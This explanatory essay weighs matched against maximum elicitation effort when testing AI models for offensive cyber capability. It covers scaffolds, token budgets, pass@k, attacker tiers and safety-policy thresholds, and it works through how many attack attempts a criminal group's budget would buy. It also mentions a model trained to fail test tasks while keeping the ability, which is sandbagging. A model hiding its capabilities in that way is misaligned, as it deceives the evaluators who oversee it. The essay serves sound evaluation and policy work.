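# How much elicitation effort to use when testing AI models for offensive cyber capability

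## What elicitation effort is and how it enters a cyber test

AI developers, government institutes and private security firms test advanced language models for offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. The result depends partly on the model and partly on how the testers run it. A model may fail to solve a hacking problem in a plain chat window but solve it when given a command line, more time and a few more tries. Elicitation is the work people do after a model's training to make it show the most capable behaviour it can produce on a task. Elicitation effort is the tokens, money, engineering, further training and expert time that go into that work. Too little effort leads to under-elicitation, where testers report a lower capability than the model would have shown with more or better elicitation.

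The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the common elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into parts and give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They can also have it produce several answers and keep the best one, place it inside a program that steers its work, or have several copies of it criticise each other. Because nobody can try every combination, a test gives only a lower bound on the capability ceiling, which is the best performance the model could reach under any elicitation.

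### From a task to a reported score

Most cyber tests use one of two kinds of task. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag, so success can be checked automatically. The model typically receives a description and some starter files. AISI's suite has 71 of these tasks, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must complete many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

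A language model only produces text, so testers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents the loop as a short algorithm. The model reads the task and proposes an action, usually a command. The scaffold executes the command on the target system, returns the output, and stores both in memory. An automatic check then tests whether the task is solved. If it is not, the model proposes another action, and the loop repeats until the model succeeds or reaches the maximum number of rounds, N. After a failed attempt, the scaffold can wipe the memory and start again, for up to k attempts in total.

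AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports ten attempts at The Last Ones by Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic. The model finished the whole attack in three of them and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A tester could accurately report this as a 30% success rate, as 69% of the steps, or as "solved". Testers do differ on this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's test of an OpenAI model, gives an average success rate of 59% for one suite, but for another it gives the number of tasks the model solved at least once, 20 of 22. Extra attempts raise the second kind of figure far more than the first.

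Success on The Last Ones may not carry over to real networks, because the range has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off an alarm. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest to date has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and both OpenAI models tested in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), so extra elicitation effort could not raise its score. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and interpreting that result requires knowing how much elicitation effort the testers used.

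### Where the evaluator chooses the effort

The most visible choice is the token budget, the cap on the text a model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count what the model reads, what it writes, and the reasoning it does before it answers. Their data include AISI's CTFs, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million. No current model can fit that much text in its context window, the text it can work with at once, so the scaffold replaces older parts of the history with a summary that the model writes. This is called context compaction. Without compaction or a similar technique, an attempt would stop when the context window filled up, and most of a large budget would go unused.

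Evaluators may choose a small budget deliberately. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks progress over time with a simple scaffold and a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI says this understates what the models can do, but it uses the low cap to keep old and new models comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate its measure. This seems reasonable for drawing a trend line, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release, since AISI found scores still rising at 100 million tokens.

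The number of attempts per task and the feedback within each attempt are separate choices. AISI usually makes five or ten attempts per task. In the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues analyse, the model was told whether it had completed the task but got no hints about partial progress. A model that is told its solution is wrong can keep searching, but without that feedback it may stop at a false solution.

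Elicitation effort also goes into the scaffold and tools. McFadyen and colleagues chose a plain scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting, and they kept their methods simple to find out what anyone could reproduce. For The Last Ones, the agent worked with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, and with other specialised software. A more ambitious team could write a scaffold for one type of target, or have the model redesign its own. Wei and colleagues tried the second approach. The model proposed new workflows, was given each one's score on practice tasks, and then proposed better ones.

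Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Wei and colleagues let a model attempt a set of practice CTFs, then trained it on the 33 attempts that succeeded, without any solutions supplied by humans.

Expert iteration is the hardest kind of effort to quantify. A specialist reads through failed attempts, finds a problem such as the agent repeating a useless command, fixes the prompt or the tool, and runs the test again. AISI's elicitation checklist includes detecting and fixing such gross failures. Results tables rarely record that two good engineers spent a week reading logs, although this may matter as much as the token budget, which is easy to report.

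Finally, testers decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Public models refuse many hacking requests, and a refusal gets the same score as a failed attempt. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so its results describe what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

Readers often cannot find out what these choices were. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 gave no token budget and 34 did not state how many independent attempts the testers made per task.

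### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60, so it has about a 40% chance of at least one success. With 50 attempts, the chance that the same model fails every time drops to about 0.08, and its chance of at least one success rises to about 92%.

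The standard measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Testers do not know the true chance per attempt, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The obvious method is to take the observed success rate p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this is biased. (It comes out too low on average, because the formula curves downward in p: an unlucky low estimate of p costs more than a lucky high one gains.) They propose making n attempts, where n is at least k, counting the c successes, and computing

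$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no success. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. There are 120 ways to choose a group of three from those ten attempts, and 35 of those groups contain only failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%, where the obvious method would have given 66%.

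These numbers depend on two conditions. The first is that failure must be partly due to chance. If a model averages 5% over a hundred tasks because it has a small chance of solving each one, repeated attempts help a great deal. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, even a thousand attempts add nothing. For this reason, pass@k has to be computed for each task and then averaged over tasks, as the E in the formula indicates.

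The other condition is that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to picking the best of k answers with a perfect checker. People don't have such a checker for much of what they use language models for, but attackers usually do. As Wei and colleagues observe, an attacker who has decrypted a message or got into a database knows it at once.

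### Targets that forget and targets that remember

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the target can return to its starting state or exists in many copies. Wei and colleagues call such targets non-stateful. A program file on the attacker's own computer is the clearest example, since a failed attempt to reverse-engineer it leaves no trace and the attacker can open a fresh copy. Stolen password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker tries to match by guessing) are another example.

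A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier actions. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a clumsy attack on a database may lead the defender to block the attacker's address. The second attempt then starts from a worse position than the first. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for these targets, which makes pass@1 the relevant score. The line depends on the defender's settings as much as on the type of attack: they count password guessing by the malware QakBot as non-stateful, yet the same guessing against a page with lockouts is stateful. (McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" in a different sense, for any task whose environment persists within a single attempt. By that usage all CTFs are stateful.)

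This matters for reading test results because the evaluator can always reset the target. Ten attempts at a cyber range are made on ten fresh networks, with no record of earlier attempts. A criminal targeting one particular company has only one network to attack, and its defenders may have set it up to record earlier attempts. A criminal who will accept any victim is closer to the test conditions, since many companies run the same software.

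The difference also affects when an attacker should use compute. Wei and colleagues distinguish deployment-time compute, which the attacker uses during the attack, from adaptation-time compute, which the attacker uses beforehand to improve the agent. Deployment-time compute covers more attempts, more rounds per attempt, and having the model rewrite its prompts after each failure. Adaptation-time compute covers fine-tuning and redesigning the scaffold. Against a target that remembers earlier attempts, an attacker can study the system from outside, build a replica, and practise on it until the agent can succeed on the first attempt. Adaptation usually takes more compute at the start, but the attacker can reuse the improved agent in every later attack.

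### Attackers on one scale

How much of this effort a real attacker would put in depends on the attacker. An attacker tier is a class of attacker defined by skill, money, staff, equipment and time. The scale used here comes from RAND, a US research organisation, which published five "operational capacity" levels in a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full.

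| Level | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but start with access |
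| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

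Each level includes the capacities of those below it, and the names are only examples of who might belong at each level. RAND concedes that a single scale is a simplification, because attackers differ in several ways. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) classifies them by six attributes instead.

Testers need to adapt the levels before using them to plan a test. RAND wrote them to work out how well a company must guard its models, and they don't specify how to split a $10,000 budget between tokens and a better scaffold. Each budget also covers only one operation. RAND notes that for states with existing infrastructure, the extra cost of one more attack is far below the full cost of developing the capability. An agent that an attacker has already adapted makes further attacks less expensive in the same way, so the budget column probably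 understates what attackers at the higher levels can bring to a single target.

### From score to decision

Most large AI developers have published safety policies that Zhang describes as nested if-then commitments. Under these policies, if a model's measured capability crosses a set threshold, the company must apply certain safeguards or limit the release. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

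OpenAI's policy has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra, based on the model's results in preliminary tests. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI later decided that Astra does meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that this requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI reports that the released model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers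 risky.

The Critical definition doesn't specify a token budget, a number of attempts or a standard of scaffolding. A model can miss such a threshold at one level of effort and cross it at another, so whoever sets the effort has some influence over the decision.

Evaluators can set elicitation effort in two main ways. Matched elicitation uses the effort that a named attacker tier could plausibly invest, so a test for OC2 would use what one capable professional could do in several weeks with $10,000. Maximum elicitation uses the greatest effort the evaluator can manage, regardless of the attacker.

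## The case for matching effort to each class of attacker

Supporters of matched elicitation argue that a score means little until readers know whose effort it represents. A team of engineers that spends a month on a scaffold might get a model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, while a lone criminal with an ordinary subscription gets 10% out of the same model. Zhang concludes that readers can't reliably interpret a result unless the evaluator names the attacker it represents, and that companies that had different attackers in mind can't compare their results, even if both report the same kind of figure.

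Comparison matters because many safety assessments measure how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do. If one company assumes an amateur attacker and another assumes a professional, they measure that addition from different starting points. Zhang likens this to ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records, where the scores of six major agencies correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because each agency chose different things to rate. A standard way of describing attackers would show where evaluators disagree about which ones to worry about, though it wouldn't make them agree.

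Help from experts causes a related problem. Suppose an agent gets stuck, and a specialist reads the log and tells it to look at a particular login service. If the agent then breaks in, it succeeded partly through the specialist's skill. That is fair if the test simulates an attack by a state agency, whose own specialists would give the same help. If it simulates an attack by an amateur, the result overstates the danger because the amateur lacks that skill. A test can also understate the danger from expert attackers if the agent fails at a step they would do themselves. Zhang proposes working out what the assumed attacker already knows and giving the model that much as hints.

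A single high score at maximum effort is also a poor guide to choosing safeguards, because it doesn't show how much effort it takes to make the model dangerous. If a few simple prompts are enough, refusals and account checks are urgent, since they may stop someone who works through a company's chat window. They do nothing against a group that runs its own copy of the model, so protecting the model from theft probably matters more if it becomes dangerous only after a state agency has worked on it for months.

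AISI holds a milder version of this view. In its 2025 elicitation protocol, it mentions that one use of elicitation experiments is to relate a model's capabilities to the means of different malicious actors. These actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the output, and their access to the computing power needed for methods such as teams of agents. But AISI also prioritises not underestimating models, so it treats matching as something extra to learn from elicitation and not as a reason to limit it.

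### Separate attackers in risk models

People who estimate the damage from cyberattacks already treat attackers separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models in a project led by the research group SaferAI. Each model combines an attacker at one of RAND's levels with a type of target and a method of attack. At the bottom, an amateur redirects invoice payments at small businesses. At the top, a state agency steals designs from a defence contractor. For each combination, the expected harm per year is roughly

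$$\text{harm} = N \times a \times \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B) \times D$$

Here N is the number of attackers of that kind, a is the number of attempts each one makes per year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. The product is the chance that an attacker using an AI model with benchmark score B completes every necessary step of the attack, where the chance for each step assumes that the step before succeeded. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separate N from a because AI may draw more people into crime and may also let existing criminals work faster.

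It matters whose success rate goes into the formula, as two made-up cases show. Suppose a thousand amateurs make ten attempts each per year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Suppose also that a state agency makes one attempt a year, with a 50% chance of doing $2 million in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year in both cases. If an evaluator then builds an expensive scaffold that no amateur could build, achieves a 10% success rate on the amateurs' targets, and uses that figure in the amateurs' model, the estimated harm from amateurs rises to $10 million a year, even though they can do no more than before.

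The nine models distinguish between attackers less than supporters of matching would like. Their benchmark input is the hardest task that an AI model can complete in a single attempt, and they use the same benchmark results for every attacker. Experts account for the differences between attackers by estimating, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model of that ability would be to develop a certain kind of malware.

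This could be evidence that actor-specific risk estimates don't need actor-specific elicitation, but without it the experts have to guess what an amateur would get out of a model from a score that somebody else's agent achieved, and they may not know how much effort went into that score. The study itself had a small version of this problem. For one of the two benchmarks, the best available result counted tasks that an agent had solved at least once in three attempts, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that using it as a single-attempt score slightly overstates the agent's ability.

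Their results also give some support to treating attackers separately, because the benefit from AI did not rise or fall steadily with the attacker's level. In the ransomware models, for example, AI increased the number of attackers going after small companies but had little effect on the number going after large ones. These numbers are weak evidence, because nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models. For the rest, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

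### Zhang's six attributes

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang developed an alternative to RAND's single scale that gives each of six attributes its own tiers. It covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. These developers can't withdraw a released model or watch how people use it, so they have to do all their thinking about attackers before release.

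| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs its own copy. Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models. Expert: changes the weights. Pioneer: achieves what others thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed. Aware: knows the concepts and can follow instructions. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: works and solves problems independently. Authoritative: innovates |
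| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who do everything. Group: about 4 to 12 with an informal leader. Specialized: 12 to 30 with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100 under central command. Institutional: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls. Dedicated: purpose-built resources that the attacker controls. Extensive: large permanent facilities |
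| Financial capacity | Minimal, Low, Moderate, High, Substantial |
| Time horizon, including preparation | Impulsive: under a day. Expedient: up to a week. Deliberate: up to a month. Sustained: up to six months. Enduring: longer |

To complete a profile, the evaluator picks one tier for each attribute, or a range if unsure. Infrastructure covers what the attacker already has, and financial capacity covers what the attacker could still buy.

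Zhang set the boundaries for financial capacity by looking for clusters in attackers' past spending, then checked them against the prices of computing power, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The main source was a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The larger sums below are in 2026 dollars.

| Tier | Range | Real operations at this level | What else costs this much |
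|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | The stabbing of the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010 (at most about $75) | Consumer access to leading AI models |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | The attempted bombings of German trains in 2006 and of an airliner in 2009 | Basic malware packages; heavy paid use of a model |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A cluster of AI chips for fine-tuning an open-weight model |
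| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | Large-scale fine-tuning of open models for harmful use |
| Substantial | Above $10 million | The sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million) | Training a leading AI model from scratch |

Only one of these real operations, Conti's, is a cyberattack, and the cost of a bombing is a poor guide to the cost of a hacking campaign. The boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million match RAND's, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Zhang used RAND's levels when choosing the attributes.

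The evidence for the time tiers has a similar weakness. For physical attacks, Zhang uses 272 American terrorism cases with known planning times, a quarter of which were planned in 20 days or less. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the median time that intruders spent inside a network before anyone detected them, which a report by the security company Mandiant puts at 14 days for 2025. Unlike the terrorism figures, Mandiant's exclude preparation, because it rarely leaves traces investigators can find. They therefore can't show how long a criminal group might spend improving an AI agent before it attacks, which is the period that matters most for elicitation.

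### From a profile to a protocol

Zhang's main proposal for elicitation is "tiered elicitation protocols", in which the evaluator chooses techniques to match the attacker's technical sophistication. A test for the Basic tier might use only prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A test for the Expert tier could add fine-tuning, systematic search for better prompts, and elaborate scaffolds. The evaluator would write down this choice before running the test.

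The attacker's remaining attributes determine other parts of the test. Prior knowledge determines what hints to give. To match an attacker with a large organisation, the evaluator would use several testers with different roles, working over many sessions. The evaluator would also explain which infrastructure tier the test's software and equipment correspond to. Time horizon affects how long testers get to learn the test environment, since those still learning it will do worse than a practised attacker. Financial capacity sets the budget, and matching it can mean spending more than evaluators usually do. Zhang warns that tests run for trivial sums may systematically underestimate attackers with moderate or large budgets. Money and time also affect the number of attempts, and Zhang points out that without a clearly defined attacker there is no good way to choose between pass@5 and pass@100.

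To hold evaluators to their choices, Zhang borrows from medicine and economics, where researchers often register their analysis plan before they see the results. In its safety policy, an AI company would describe the attackers it worries about, using all six attributes. With each major model, it would report how its tests dealt with each attribute. An independent body would audit the policy whenever the company changed its profiles, and the tests at every major release. The same body would keep a public register of profiles and results, with dangerous details removed. Each profile would be dated before the results were known, and anyone could see which tiers nobody had tested.

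### A five-person criminal group as a test specification

Zhang gives one full example for cyberattacks, a group of five people who want money quickly. Zhang rates the group Advanced for technical sophistication, Aware for domain knowledge, Group for organisation, Dedicated for infrastructure, Moderate for finance and Expedient for time. The group fits poorly on RAND's scale because it has half the staff of a typical OC3 operation and may have an OC3 budget, but its time horizon of at most a week is closer to an amateur's.

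Zhang's description of the group doesn't quite fit these tiers. Zhang mentions "intermediate technical fluency" and rented infrastructure, but the profile rates the group's technical sophistication as Advanced, one tier above Intermediate, and the Dedicated tier is for infrastructure that the attacker controls. The difference in sophistication affects the test because an Intermediate group would only run a model with an existing scaffold, while an Advanced group would build its own. The specification below follows the tiers. Zhang suggests several continuous sessions for this group but leaves most other settings open, so the rest of the specification is an attempt to apply the scheme.

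| Setting | What follows from the profile | What the evaluator still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | A custom scaffold with memory, outside tools and multi-step workflows; commercially available exploit tools | The quality of the scaffold, and whether the group already had it when the week began |
| Fine-tuning | None, since only the Expert tier can change a model's weights | Whether the group could download a model that someone else has fine-tuned |
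| Budget | $50,000 to $1 million for the whole operation | The point in that range, and the share that goes to tokens |
| Attempts | As many as the money and one week allow | Tokens per attempt, the number of agents running at once, and whether the target tolerates failed attempts |
| Human help | Up to five people who know basic concepts and can follow instructions, but know little about the target | How many hours they put in, and when they may step in |
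| Sessions | Several connected sessions within seven days, with notes and files carried over | Their number and length, and whether time spent learning the environment counts |
| Safeguards | Nothing definite, although the group is able to run an open-weight model itself | Whether it does so or has to get round a company's safeguards |

The right-hand column can change the result a great deal. Suppose the group spends half its money on tokens and pays $3 per million, the April 2026 price Zhang gives for text written by the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. An attempt that uses 100 million tokens, AISI's cap for The Last Ones, then costs about $300. (The real cost would probably be lower, since text that a model reads is usually cheaper.) Within the same profile, the group can afford 83 attempts at the bottom of the budget range and 1,666 at the top. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a task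 on each independent attempt and the group can restart the target at will, 83 attempts give it a 57% chance of at least one success, while 1,666 make success practically certain.

Time and the target also limit the number of attempts. A group that can run only a few agents at once may use up its week before it spends its budget. If the target keeps a record of earlier attempts, the relevant success rate is the rate for a single attempt. The number of attempts therefore depends on the target as much as on the attacker, and none of Zhang's six attributes describes the target.

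### Objections to matching

Real attackers are strong in some attributes and weak in others. This group, for example, has plenty of money but knows little about its targets. Zhang sees this unevenness as a reason to use six attributes, since a single label such as "moderately capable" would hide it. But the attributes are not independent. Zhang's definition of financial capacity includes hiring people and buying services, so a group with $500,000 could pay someone to fine-tune a model and in effect move up to the Expert tier. An evaluator who considers each attribute separately would leave fine-tuning out of the test and could miss this possibility.

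The tiers also allow 12,500 profiles, which is too many to test. Murray and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem in risk modelling. They counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and proposed narrowing them down by historical record, plausibility and how much AI is likely to help. Evaluators could agree on a handful of standard profiles in the same way, though a selection based on past attacks might leave out ones that only AI makes possible.

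Data on the strongest attackers is thin. Zhang calls the tier above $10 million a preliminary attempt, and its main real-world example is a chemical weapons programme from the 1990s. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish almost nothing about their organisation, costs or failed attempts, and that victims often keep quiet too. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a top state agency attacks a defence target with and without AI. But this may be less of a problem for matching than it seems, because no evaluator has the resources of an attacker at RAND's highest level. An evaluator testing for that attacker should use all the effort available and treat the result as a lower bound, so matched and maximum elicitation are the same for the top tier. Missing data probably does more harm in the middle of the scale, where a better estimate of a criminal group's spending would change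 the test.

An evaluator can also misjudge an attacker for whom there is data. Underestimating the attacker is the more serious error, because it may lead a company to release a model that it can't take back. Overestimating the attacker wastes money and may lead to needless restrictions. Using a range for each class of attacker and testing at the upper end would help.

Matching effort to each class of attacker would not help if the model itself makes the attacker more capable. Zhang defines prior domain knowledge as what the attacker knows without AI, but sets no such condition for technical sophistication. An amateur could ask a model to build the scaffold, and Wei and colleagues have already had a model improve its own workflow. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack with no human attacker guiding it, and with an agent like that, the five criminals' knowledge of networks hardly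 matters. Zhang suggests testing how well a model fills gaps in this group's knowledge, but that seems out of date for such agents. A matched test for amateurs should at least let the agent write its own tools and plans, since an amateur would get those for the price of the tokens.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also accept that adequate elicitation depends on the threat, but they don't want evaluators limited to the attacker's means. They argue that to show outsiders couldn't misuse a model, evaluators may need things ordinary users lack, such as a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. If the concern is an AI system causing harm on its own, there is no human attacker to match, and evaluators have to elicit close to the model's full capability.

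Finally, a developer could choose a weak attacker at the start to get a low score, since pre-registration only stops it from choosing the attacker after seeing the results. Zhang's auditors would check that the policy covers all six attributes and that the tests follow the declared profiles, so a company that declared only amateurs and tested for amateurs would pass. The public register would offer some protection, because outsiders could see the empty tiers and ask about them.

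Barnett and Thiergart's proposal deals with this more directly. Developers would have to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, outside experts would review the justifications, and regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. A company would then have to defend its choice of attacker as well as disclose it. Current policies fall far short of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, one of which asks whether elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. The median overall score was 18%, and seven of the twelve companies got zero for involving internal auditors. Unless these policies change, matched elicitation would in practice leave the choice of attacker to the company that wants to release the model.

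## The case for always testing at maximum effort

Under maximum elicitation, evaluators test every model as hard as they can, so a company can't get a low score by declaring that it expects only weak attackers. Supporters make some arguments that apply to every model and others that apply mainly to models whose weights the public can download.

### METR's guidelines from 2024

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an early version of this position in 2024. Its elicitation guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of later improvement. METR wrote them with tests of general autonomous ability in mind but intended them to work for other capabilities too.

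METR gave three reasons for measuring more than the model as it stands. First, someone may modify the model later, for example because the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or an employee has access to them. Second, even if the weights are secure, it is hard to predict the most that users will achieve with clever prompts and tools once many of them start experimenting. Third, a developer could train a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if evaluators try to draw that ability out.

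Evaluators don't have to make every improvement themselves. They start with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold and tools available, practise on one set of tasks, and run the model on a separate test set. They then read the failed attempts and judge how easily someone could fix each failure.

METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task. Examples include a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits an unchecked answer with plenty of token budget left. Evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, help the agent past it and let it continue, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to reduce these on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.

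When an agent on a cyber range fails for a fixable reason, such as a refusal, helping it past that point and letting it continue gives a better estimate of its capability than counting the failure as a success. An agent that refuses at step 3 of 32 might have got stuck at step 10 anyway.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this by having another team try to beat the score. This standard is lower than maximum elicitation, because evaluators don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untried strategies would work. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses, since it hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation. But the guidelines give evaluators a stopping point. Without one, a developer that wants a low score could hire a small team and call that team's best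 effort the maximum.

### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

Supporters of maximum elicitation argue that evaluators should err towards too much effort because missing a danger costs far more than a false alarm. A simple calculation shows when that is a good reason to restrict a model. (The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real model.)

Suppose a model fails a set of attack tasks at the effort most criminals could afford, but succeeds when evaluators use much more. Let L be the damage if attackers reach that higher effort with an unrestricted model, and q the chance that they do. Restricting the model costs C in lost benefits, whether or not the restriction turns out to be necessary. Releasing the model has an expected cost of qL, so restriction pays when

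$$qL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

If L is 100 and C is 2, restriction pays when q is above 2%. At a q of 1%, the expected damage is 1 and the developer should release the model. At 5% it is 5, and restriction saves 3. The threshold moves in proportion to C and in inverse proportion to L:

| Case | L | C | Restriction pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 2% |
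| Ten times the damage | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| A fifth of the damage | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Restriction costs five times as much | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Restriction costs a quarter as much | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

These thresholds assume that restriction prevents all of the damage. If it prevents only half, the 2% threshold doubles to 4%.

Uncertainty about L can also greatly change the answer. Suppose a missed danger has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 910. The average loss is 100, so the threshold is still 2%, but a developer that considered only the likely case would set it at 20%. The decision then depends mostly on a rare disaster whose size nobody can estimate well.

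The same numbers give the value of a high-effort test. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous at the higher effort, and q is 30%. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3, and restricting it has a loss of 2. If the developer tests first and restricts the model only if it is dangerous, the expected loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, plus the cost of running the test. A reliable test is therefore worth up to 1.8, almost as much as the loss from restricting the model. But if q is only 1%, the test is worth nothing for this decision, because the developer should release the model whatever the result.

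This limits what the argument can prove, because estimating q requires some idea of who the attackers are and what resources they have, and matched elicitation starts from the same information. With maximum elicitation, evaluators can leave that work until after the test and skip it if the model fails. A developer that restricts every model that succeeds at maximum effort is in effect assuming that q is always above the threshold.

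*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) comes close to making that assumption. It recommends treating test results as lower bounds, keeping conservative safety margins, and testing models without their safeguards to prepare for the worst case, even if attackers are extremely unlikely to bypass those safeguards. This makes sense if the worst case is bad enough, but with an L of 100 and a C of 2, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would not justify restricting the model.

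### Weights that nobody can take back

L is larger when a developer can't correct a mistake. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can update the filters, close accounts or shut the model down, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this for copies that people have downloaded. Zhang points out that people who download the weights can also train away the model's safety behaviour and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

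To continue the illustration, suppose attackers do 5 units of damage a month with a dangerous model. If the developer of a closed model notices after two months and stops them, L is 10. If the weights are public and the model stays useful to attackers for 20 months, L is 100. With a C of 2 in both cases, the threshold for q is 20% for the closed model and 2% for the open one. A developer might therefore reasonably offer a model as a service but refuse to publish its weights. (The figure for the closed model depends on the developer noticing the attacks, which competent attackers will try to hide.)

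Maximum elicitation is easiest to defend before an open-weight release. OpenAI, for example, ran a worst-case fine-tuning study before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025.

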